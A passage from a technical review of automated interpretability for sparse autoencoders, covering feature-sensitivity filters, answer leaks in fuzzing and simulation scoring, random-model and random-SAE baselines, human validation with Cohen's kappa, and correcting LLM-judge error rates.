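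The score also ignores how strongly a feature activates. A feature just above its threshold on a text counts as fully active, and one just below it counts as a miss. Tian and colleagues leave using activation strengths to future work.

### What the filters remove

Tian and colleagues tested only features that had at least fifteen activating snippets in 2 million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of those snippets after they were cut to 21 tokens. Without the second condition, a feature that needs a long context could fail on a generated text simply because the text is short.

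The second rule removes a great many features, and more of them from wider dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Tested for truncation, per SAE | Remaining | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

The average for a million-feature dictionary therefore describes only about a fifth of the features that were common enough to test. The rest depend on longer contexts or activate only weakly on some of their examples. The frequency rule also excludes features that wide dictionaries are meant to add, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that larger SAEs tend to have features for rarer concepts.

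The filter probably didn't cause sensitivity to fall with width. Features that fail on their own shortened examples would presumably do worse on new text, so removing more of them from wide dictionaries should narrow the gap. Tian and colleagues repeated the Gemma Scope comparison with other cut-offs, and sensitivity fell with width at each one. They also reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same distribution of activation frequencies, and both trends remained.

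Neither check tests the effect of longer snippets. A feature that needs eight tokens of context would pass the filter but could fail on a generated text with a five-token opening. If wider dictionaries have more such features among those that pass the filter, short openings would exaggerate the fall in sensitivity.

For the SAEBench dictionaries, the paper's appendix gives average sensitivities before and after the 90% rule. Across all 112 SAEs, the average rises from 0.830 to 0.983. These are the figures for Gemma 2 2B at 65,000 features, where PAnneal is a design that changes its sparsity penalty during training:

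| Design | All features | After the filter | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAnneal | 0.893 | 0.986 | 24.9% |
| ReLU | 0.848 | 0.983 | 35.0% |
| JumpReLU | 0.834 | 0.979 | 39.2% |
| Gated | 0.826 | 0.978 | 42.7% |
| TopK | 0.820 | 0.979 | 41.0% |
| BatchTopK | 0.814 | 0.980 | 42.1% |
| Matryoshka | 0.776 | 0.979 | 49.7% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that the filter affects measured sensitivity more than the design does. Filtering raises the overall average by 0.153, while the best and worst designs in this table differ by 0.117 before filtering and 0.008 after. A paper that filtered its features would report a much higher sensitivity than one that didn't, even for the same SAE.

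However, the column may be mislabelled and may instead show the average share of shortened snippets that still activate a feature. A feature passes the 90% rule only if at least fourteen of its fifteen snippets still activate it, so this average must lie between 0.93 and 1 for the surviving features. All eighteen filtered averages in the full table fall between 0.978 and 0.987, which is consistent with this reading. The table also differs from the main text, where ReLU SAEs have the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B; in the table they come second. If the column is mislabelled in this way, the rise to 0.983 follows from the cut-off and doesn't show how the filter changes sensitivity to generated text.

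### Later tests with paraphrases

The study closest to a replication is *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), in which Huang, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase real texts and measured how often a feature active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input, on GPT-2 small. They grouped features by frequency and called those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs rare.

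Sensitivity for rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Huang and colleagues also varied width and $k$ separately and found that $k$ was responsible, since average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$ but hardly changed with width. Tian and colleagues had instead found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries and higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features.

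The two studies differ in design, models and range of widths, so both results may be right. Changing $k$ also changes how often features are active, and therefore which ones count as rare. In a further check by Huang and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, with $k$ fixed at 64, rare-feature sensitivity was 0.672 with 16,384 features and 0.647 with 65,536. These figures weakly support Tian and colleagues' result, though each comes from only three SAEs.

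The paraphrase study also suggests why features drop out. On a Gemma Scope SAE, features barely above their activation threshold on the original text were inactive on the paraphrase 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those furthest above it. Many misses may therefore be small changes in activation strength that cross the threshold. If the same is true of generated text, a score based on activation strength would probably vary less than one that records only whether a feature is active.

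The choice of texts made a large difference to measured sensitivity. Huang and colleagues scored the same five SAEs on two collections of paraphrases, and rare-feature sensitivity was 0.585 on one and 0.467 on the other. This difference of 0.12 is nearly twice the drop they had found when width and $k$ increased together. Comparing sensitivity between papers that use different texts is therefore risky, as is comparing autointerp scores.

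Their method has a weakness that Tian and colleagues' test avoids. They averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text and gave the SAE that average, although they had trained it on single tokens. In a control with paraphrases of unrelated texts, rare features were active 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the true paraphrases. Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore does not come from shared meaning. Tian and colleagues report no equivalent control for activations, but they could add one with little extra computation by measuring each feature's activation on the texts generated for other features.

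## High scores without a good explanation or a trained model

Researchers usually take a high autointerp score to mean that the description is good and that the feature is something real in the language model. This inference rests on three assumptions:

- The scorer got more answers right than it could have without the description.
- It did so because the description fits the feature, so another feature's description would have done worse.
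- If a description fits a feature, the language model learned that feature in training.

Rerunning an evaluation can't detect any of these flaws, because a flaw that affects every run equally doesn't make the scores vary. Researchers use controls instead. They answer the test items without the description, give the scorer the wrong description, or replace the trained model or SAE with a random one.

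### Answering fuzzing items by counting marks

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a program can do using only how the test items were constructed. Chen calls such a program an explanation-free rule. It can use the positions of tokens and marks, but not the description or the text.

The main test used fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Chen sampled 500 features at random. These features have 1,001 runs in total, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 25 windows of 17 tokens. The feature is active in 20 of them (the positives) and inactive in 5 (the negatives), and every window has some tokens marked. Chen graded the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the fraction of positives accepted and the fraction of negatives rejected. For yes-or-no answers, AUC equals this average.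 Always answering yes on such a run would give an ordinary accuracy of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

The leak comes from how the program places the marks. In a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the window. A negative has no activations to use, so the program marks $n$ tokens at random, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. This count includes every token with an activation above zero, a much lower threshold than 30% of the maximum. Negatives therefore tend to have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for positives.

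Suppose, with invented numbers, that the watermelon feature has activations of 40, 15, 6 and 2 on four tokens of every positive. The threshold for marking a token is 12, so every positive has two marks, while every negative has four because $n$ is 4. Anyone who noticed this difference could answer every item correctly without knowing that the feature relates to watermelons.

Chen's count rule answers yes unless an item has exactly $n$ marks. It never accepts a negative, and it wrongly rejects only the 6% or so of positives that happen to have $n$ marks:

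$$\text{balanced accuracy}\approx\frac{0.94+1}{2}=0.97$$

The exact figure is 0.969. The language models, which had both the text and the description, averaged 0.838.

The count rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen supplies $n$, which depends on the positives' activations. Chen therefore also tried rules that use only the marks:

| Scorer or rule | What it uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
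| Language models | Description, text and marks | 0.838 |
| Yes unless the item has $n$ marks | Marks of one item, plus $n$ | 0.969 |
| Yes if the item has fewer marks than the run's largest count | Marks of the whole run | 0.905 |
| Yes if the marks form one unbroken span | Marks of one item | 0.924 |
| Yes if the centre token has a mark | Marks of one item | 0.979 |

The centre rule works because Neuronpedia centres these windows on the feature's peak, so nearly all positives have a mark at the centre. The negatives' marks come from a fixed random seed and almost never fall there. If they fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880.

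Chen thought of the largest-count and unbroken-span rules after seeing the count rule's result, so they might have fit that sample by chance. To check, Chen fixed both rules in advance and applied them to another 500 features. The rules scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the language models. The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is much weaker, because Chen found only 27 stored runs. The largest-count rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.13 to 0.17. The unbroken-span rule scored 0.730.

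Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the public scoring code. The order of the items in a run depends on the seed and on $n$, and the code reproduced the stored order in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked. The reconstruction is therefore probably right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell which version of the code produced the runs.

### Whether the leak affects real scores

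If a rule that ignores the explanation scores high, that proves the items give away the answer, but the language models may not have used the giveaway. Chen found little evidence that they did. Neither Gemini nor Llama was less likely to accept positives with $n$ marks. However, Gemini accepted positives with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than other positives from the same run. For Llama, the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. Gemini's gap could also arise because windows with an unmarked centre are harder to judge, though they would have to be much harder for Gemini than for Llama.

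Removing the leak gives a more direct test. For any rule that uses only the marks, Chen shows that

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if marks have the same distribution in positives and negatives, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Chen therefore gave each negative the marks of a positive of the same length. The count rule fell to 0.499 and the centre rule to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 on the original items in Chen's own run, and its score changed by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Llama evidently didn't depend on the leak. Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer available, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead, and its score rose by 0.028. However, a quarter of Gemma's replies were unreadable, and the comparison covers only 386 of the 500 features.

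Chen also looked for changes in rankings and found none, but these tests were weak. Paulo and colleagues had published a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,000 features than for one of 16,000. With Llama as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap between the two by only 0.004. But the smaller dictionary scored slightly higher with either set of marks, by margins small enough to be noise, so the run didn't reproduce the published ordering that the leak might have explained.

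For single features, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred snippets and again on longer windows cut from ordinary text at random offsets. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on the centred snippets correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with the results of a rule that always predicts a peak at the centre. Chen's preregistered verdict was that the position of the peak influences the scores but was not shown to reorder the features. Chen then planted a centre cue, and the test detected no reordering in any of 200 trials. The cue had hardly changed the ranking, so it remains unknown whether the test would detect a cue that did.

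### Leaks in other tests

Fuzzing tests run today may leak the answers in a different way. In its default mode, EleutherAI's current library, delphi, always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in negatives, while only 4% of positives have a mark there. Answering yes whenever that token is unmarked scored 0.978 on items that Chen built from the library's code.

In simulation scoring, simple rules that ignore the explanation can also outscore a simulator that uses it. On Neuronpedia's snippets, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all the others gives a mean correlation of 0.73 with the true activations, while Jev, with the description, reached 0.48. In the data that OpenAI released with the original simulation study, each neuron's five most strongly activating passages come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 elsewhere gives 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged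 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so it can't have exploited this, but the comparison shows that a rule can score higher than GPT-4 by picking the right passages, even if it can't tell one token in a passage from another.

Chen separates the two kinds of credit by splitting the correlation:

$$r=r_b\sqrt{B\hat{B}}+r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages and $r_b$ is the correlation between passage averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is $B$ for the true activations and $\hat{B}$ for the predictions. A rule that predicts the same value for every token in a passage has $\hat{B}=1$, which makes the second term zero, so its score can't exceed $\sqrt{B}$. On OpenAI's data, $\sqrt{B}$ averages 0.288. A good description should help pick out the right passages, so it's fair for the score to reward that, but only $r_w$ measures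 whether the description also picks out the right tokens.

SAEBench avoids these particular leaks. Its windows also centre on the feature's peaks, but they are unmarked, and the scorer only has to identify which windows activate the feature.

### What "None" scores in SAEBench

SAEBench has a simpler problem, which is that most of the correct answers are no. Ten of its fourteen test windows are random, and the scorer may answer "None". If the feature is silent in all ten, that answer earns

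$$\frac{10}{14}\approx0.714$$

without any use of the description. Chanin provides a useful comparison with a random SAE. Its weights are random, but it has a threshold that keeps about 125 features active per token, as in the trained 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary. Chanin scored both in a reduced run, with 200 features and three seeds:

| Answers or SAE | Score | Correct windows out of 14 |
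|---|---|---|
| "None" for every feature, if all random windows are silent | 0.714 | 10.0 |
| Random SAE | 0.694 | 9.7 |
| Trained SAE, reduced run | 0.790 | 11.1 |
| Trained SAE, full run | 0.820 | 11.5 |

The trained SAE's score of 0.790 amounts to only about one more correct window than "None" would get, though it is far above a coin flip. A reader who took 0.5 as the score for knowing nothing could also mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

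The comparison with 0.714 is only approximate, because a random window sometimes activates the feature. With 125 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature is active on about 0.8% of tokens. A window has 21 tokens, so on average at most 16% of random windows would activate a given feature, if few features are completely inactive. The true score for "None" is therefore between about 0.60 and 0.71. The random SAE's 0.694 is near the top of this range, so some of its descriptions may have helped the scorer a little.

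A description that scores below "None" isn't necessarily useless either. A scorer that accepts three of the four active windows but rejects only six of the ten silent ones gets 9/14, or 0.64. Its balanced accuracy is 0.675, which is clearly better than guessing. Reporting balanced accuracy would remove the ambiguity, because "None" would score 0.5 however many random windows were silent.

The autointerp score distinguishes the trained SAE from the random one, with a gap of 0.096 compared to standard deviations of about 0.01 across seeds. A small gap between two trained SAEs is harder to interpret. Only about 0.29 of the scale lies above 0.714, so a difference of 0.03 is about a tenth of the usable range.

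### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs as usual but randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model, on the model before any training, and on two versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. One of those two versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time.

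Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart on small models. This fits an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic, who could easily tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their scores.

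A random network can still keep words apart. Every occurrence of "watermelon" starts from the same embedding, and random weights transform that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a watermelon feature in an untrained network. The description would be accurate and the high score deserved, but the feature would not show anything the model had learned in training. Heap and colleagues show features like this from the randomised networks, including one that is active on "small", which the explainer described as adjectives of size, and another that is active on "tasks".

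The noise control also helps show whether the leaks that Chen found could explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues based their fuzzing test on delphi, so their items may have given away some answers. But the control used items from the same code and scored near chance, which suggests that any leak wasn't enough by itself to produce high scores.

To distinguish simple features from more complex ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

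$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

If "watermelon" is a single token, a feature that is active only on that word has an entropy of 0. A feature spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of $\log 4$. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the noise control also had high entropy and its descriptions were useless. Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and high scores.

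The overlapping curves for trained and random models don't rule out a modest difference in scores. Each score covers only 100 features, and Heap and colleagues repeated the evaluation with several seeds only on the smallest model. They argue that a high average score can't establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

### Random parts in the sparse autoencoder

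Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised either the SAE's encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or its decoder, which gives the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a frozen random decoder, a "soft-frozen" decoder that had to stay close to its random starting point, or a frozen random encoder. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features per SAE and judged 100 passages for each feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, so "None" would score only 0.5.

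Chanin's shuffled decoder was a similar check. The studies become easier to compare when we list which parts were random:

| Control | Language model | Encoder | Decoder | Autointerp result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, randomised model | Random | Trained | Trained | Close to the normal model at large sizes |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen or soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | Random or partly random | 0.87 to 0.88, against 0.90 |
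| Chanin, shuffled decoder | Trained | Trained | Shuffled | 0.790, against 0.790 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Trained | Random | Trained | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Chanin, random SAE | Trained | Random | Random | 0.694, against 0.790 |

The scores stay high when the encoder is trained and drop when it is random, because autointerp depends only on when features are active. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that scores fell sharply in the later layers when they trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with a million tokens instead of a billion.

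Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match fully trained SAEs. For autointerp, this conclusion is based on the baselines with random decoders, whose encoders still learned when to activate each feature. The result is a good reason not to treat the autointerp score as evidence about feature directions, but it doesn't show that the score is insensitive to learning in general.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. Suppose training favours a direction $f$ at right angles to $r$. The decoder can then learn

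$$w=0.8\,r+0.6\,f$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any random starting point. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out this kind of partial alignment.

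The frozen encoder is a stricter test of what autointerp measures, and its result is more mixed. About 30% of its features score above 0.7, and these are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because guessing on 100 balanced passages has a standard error of 0.05, which puts 0.7 four standard errors above chance. Random directions in a trained model's activation space evidently sometimes match something a sentence can describe, so a few impressive examples from a dictionary are weak evidence that its training worked.

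The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is hard to interpret because the autointerp comparison was run only once. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their other tests with three seeds. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons and in about two thirds of the probing and causal editing comparisons. The baselines often come close to the fully trained SAEs, but "match" is too strong a word for the results as a whole.

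Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric. For autointerp, the frozen encoder should be the most informative baseline. Comparing against a randomised language model instead tests whether the features depend on anything the model learned.

### A standard for scores

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. Let $S_G$ be the best score that any explanation-free rule in a chosen set achieves on the same items. With the real description $e$ and a shuffled one $\tilde{e}$, taken from another feature, the scorer should satisfy

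$$\text{score}(e)>S_G\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{score}(\tilde{e})\le S_G$$

If a scorer fails the first condition, a rule that ignores the description could have done as well. If it fails the second, it can beat the rules even with the wrong description, perhaps by using a cue that none of the rules cover.

On Neuronpedia's original fuzzing items, $S_G$ is 0.979, so even a very good scorer would probably fail. With matched marks, $S_G$ is about 0.5, and Llama 3.1 70B easily passes the first condition at 0.86. Chen doesn't report a shuffled control on those items, but randomly assigned descriptions scored close to chance on the fuzzing items of Paulo and colleagues.

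Chen's fullest test uses simulation on windows cut at random offsets. Jev scored 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Always predicting a peak at the centre scored 0.003, and the best fixed position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015. Read strictly, Jev passes the second condition if the set of rules includes the best fixed position, but fails if it includes only the centre rule. The condition needs a margin for noise, because such a small difference shouldn't decide the result.

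Chen also recommends four changes to how researchers build and report these tests:

- Report the score of the best explanation-free rule beside every scorer's result.
- Cut windows at random offsets, and include the special token that normally begins a text when computing activations. Without it, Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's.
- Draw the marks on negatives from the same distribution as those on positives.
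- Report the within-passage part of a simulation score separately.

Both conditions are still fairly easy to meet, because a shuffled description is usually about something unrelated. If the watermelon feature had the description "fruit", the scorer would probably beat both the rules and a shuffled description about court cases. A harder control would use a near miss, such as "melons" or "summer food", and check that the real description scores higher.

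## Human validation: what people have checked and what agreement shows

People have tested automated interpretability in three ways. They have done the scorer's task themselves to see whether they agree with its verdicts, compared generated texts with real examples, and written their own descriptions to see whether these score better than the explainer's. These checks measure different things, so a scorer can agree closely with people on easy passages and still give a low score to a description that people would find useful.

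### Whether the scorer's verdicts match people's

Jin and colleagues had three annotators carry out the full explain-then-score procedure on 30 features. For each feature, each annotator read the activating passages, wrote a one-sentence description, and picked out which of fifteen new passages should activate the feature. Each annotator gave 450 verdicts, and on average 97.3% matched GPT-5-mini's. Their scores for individual features agreed less well with the model's, with correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators. With only 30 features, the 95% interval around the average correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

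The 97.3% match rate and the correlation of 0.74 are compatible. The match rate means an average of 0.4 mismatched verdicts per feature. If the mismatches are random, the correlation implies that the features' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.06, or one verdict in fifteen. GPT-5-mini can therefore probably replace a person on clear features, but the study had few difficult features to test it on.

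Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges in their own study of intruder detection, where the scorer picks the one passage out of five that doesn't activate the feature. Across 56 features, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for a human reader.

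In a smaller comparison on 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each feature had only three to five prompts, so a person's score for a feature has a standard error of about 0.24. A correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high given that much noise, which may be because the two people saw the same prompts. The gap between 0.86 and 0.69 also shows that a judge's apparent quality can depend heavily on who checks it.

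GPT-4o and human annotators have also rated the same 100 features of an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B. They labelled each feature as low-level, high-level or undiscernible, and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. The percentages in the three categories were nearly identical, and most ratings differed by less than 2 points. The similar percentages don't show that the raters agreed on individual features, because two raters can use a label equally often but apply it to different features. The small rating differences are also limited evidence of agreement, because GPT-4o's average rating for this type of SAE was above 4.4, so ratings of two unrelated features would often be within a point of each other.

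Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check in *From Input to Output*. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rates how well a description connects what activates a feature with what the feature does to the model's output. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and their pass-or-fail decisions matched the judge's on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. The 95% confidence interval for 37 out of 40 is 80% to 97%.

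### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement rates are hard to interpret when most of the right answers are no. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), the language model Qwen3-235B and a panel of three psychologists separately judged whether each of 723 candidate SAE features was valid. The psychologists settled their disagreements by discussion. The published totals give this table:

| | Psychologists: valid | Psychologists: not valid | Total |
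|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: valid | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen3: not valid | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Qwen3's judgments matched the psychologists' on 505 of the 723 features (70%), but a program that rejected every candidate would have matched them on 585 (81%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of saying yes:

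$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here chance agreement is

$$p_e=\frac{286}{723}\cdot\frac{138}{723}+\frac{437}{723}\cdot\frac{585}{723}\approx0.565$$

which gives $\kappa=(0.698-0.565)/(1-0.565)\approx0.31$. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the program that rejects everything gets 0.

The same raw agreement can correspond to very different values of kappa. For *Many Are My Names* (2026), two people separately decided whether each of 191 texts showed the effect that a judge had attributed to steering a feature. They agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.85. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked a language model's annotations agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. Nearly all the annotations were correct, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. The sample had too few errors to show whether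 the experts could recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't prove that they were careless.

Jin and colleagues' match rate of 97.3% indicates strong agreement by this measure. In the test they print for a feature about round shapes, six of the fifteen passages contain "round" or "circular". If a third of all verdicts were positive, the match rate would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94.

Two raters' scores can correlate highly and still disagree, because correlation ignores a constant difference between them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses both correlation and kappa, and compares each judge's kappa with the 0.801 that its human annotators reached among themselves.

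### Whether generated text resembles the real examples

The generation test for feature sensitivity is only fair if the generated texts really do resemble the feature's known examples. Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from:

| Kind of text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but didn't activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
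| Another real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable", 96% at least "closely related" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The percentages correspond to 49 of the 62 generated texts and 20 of the 24 real examples. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times0.21}{62}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{24}}\approx0.092$$

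The 95% interval therefore runs from 22 points worse for the generated texts to 14 points better. The two kinds of text may be equally convincing, but the study is too small to rule out a considerable difference.

Even so, poor texts are unlikely to explain most of the low sensitivity scores. Suppose a feature is active on two of its ten generated texts. Excluding 21% of the eight misses as poor imitations would raise its sensitivity only from 0.20 to about 0.24. The correction would be larger if the poor imitations were concentrated in a few features, but an average over 62 texts can't show whether they were.

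The unrelated texts were an easy control, since it takes little care to tell a passage about watermelons from one about court cases. Tian and colleagues didn't include generated texts that activated the feature. If people had found those more convincing than the 62 failures, that would have suggested that the generator caused some of the failures.

### Whether people write better descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on the forum LessWrong, began with descriptions from EleutherAI's delphi library for 50 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary. They judged that 19 of the 50 failed at least one of their five criteria, which included covering most of the feature's activations and having clear boundaries. They then built an agent that tests its hypotheses on new text, and also had interpretability researchers write descriptions by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets on 27 features:

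| Source of descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts scored 16 points lower than delphi on average and 27 points lower on detection, and they had the best score on only one feature. The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi, but the experts' figure is for detection alone and the other two are averages.

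The experts may have written weak descriptions. One expert described a feature as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this description scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, though Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when tested by hand. They consider the experts' descriptions better overall, but they chose the criteria themselves and report no blinded ratings by other readers.

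There is also good evidence that the score depends on something other than accuracy. Delphi's description of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A scorer applying the longer description correctly would still accept every passage containing "so far", and few randomly chosen passages would contain the other two phrases, so the low score looks like the scorer's failure to apply a more complete description. For another feature, the expert described which words the feature makes the model expect next. That may be the most useful thing to know about the feature, but it doesn't help a scorer predict which passages activate it.

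Embedding scores also fit this second explanation. They measure whether a description is closer in meaning to activating passages than to non-activating ones, without needing a language model to follow the description's wording. The three sources scored within two points of one another, but embedding scoring may be too coarse to distinguish the sources.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the result as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high any description can score. The experts' low scores don't support this, because they were far below the supposed limit. The best score for each feature is more relevant. It averaged 91.6% for features active mainly on one token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones, though each group had only five features.

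If people could use the experts' descriptions to pick out the passages that activate each feature, the fault would lie with the scorer. He et al. ran this kind of test on automated descriptions. Three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two passages activated each feature. With the best method's descriptions, they averaged 43.67 correct answers, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

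### How judge error can reverse a comparison

Detection and fuzzing mark the scorer's answers against recorded activations, so this step doesn't need human labels. Human labels are needed when the model's judgment is itself the result, such as when it rates passages for purity, judges whether steering worked, or grades a description as right or wrong. In the earlier example, Qwen3 accepted 40% of the candidate features, while the psychologists accepted 19%.

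Suppose a judge grades descriptions, and a share $\theta$ of them are correct by human standards. The judge accepts correct descriptions with probability $q_1$ and rejects wrong ones with probability $q_0$. (These are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, not the feature's.) As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain, the share it accepts is then

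$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge has the same error rates on two dictionaries, the gap between them shrinks by the factor $J=q_1+q_0-1$ but keeps its sign. Different error rates can reverse it. In this invented example, dictionary B has vaguer descriptions, and the judge more often accepts wrong ones:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions, $\theta$ | 0.70 | 0.66 |
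| Correct ones accepted, $q_1$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong ones rejected, $q_0$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions accepted, $p$ | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Dictionary A is better by 0.04, but the judge puts B ahead by 0.04.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions by 0.048, but a judge based on Mistral Large put the difference at −0.127, with a 95% interval well below zero, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

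### Correcting the comparison with human labels

If people label a random sample of the descriptions that the judge has graded, researchers can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ and solve the equation for $\theta$. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

The hats mark estimates, and $J$ is the same factor as before. For dictionary B, this gives $(0.73-0.40)/0.50=0.66$, which is correct. Each dictionary needs its own sample for estimating error rates, because with A's error rates, B's estimate would be 0.76 and its false lead would grow from 0.04 to 0.06. In Fiedler's biology example, sharing one set of error rates widened a false gap from 0.127 to 0.330.

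Prediction-powered inference is another method, and Fiedler tested a version called PPI++. It starts from the average human label $\bar Y$ in the sample and adjusts it by how far the judge's average on all the descriptions differs from its average on the sample:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human labels more closely. For example, if people accept 72% of a sample of dictionary A's descriptions, and the judge accepts 71% of the sample but 69% of all the descriptions, a weight of 0.69 gives an estimate of 70.6%.

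With 200 human labels per dictionary and a very large number of judge verdicts, the methods would give these results for the invented example:

| Method | Expected lead for A | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | −0.04 | Close to 0 |
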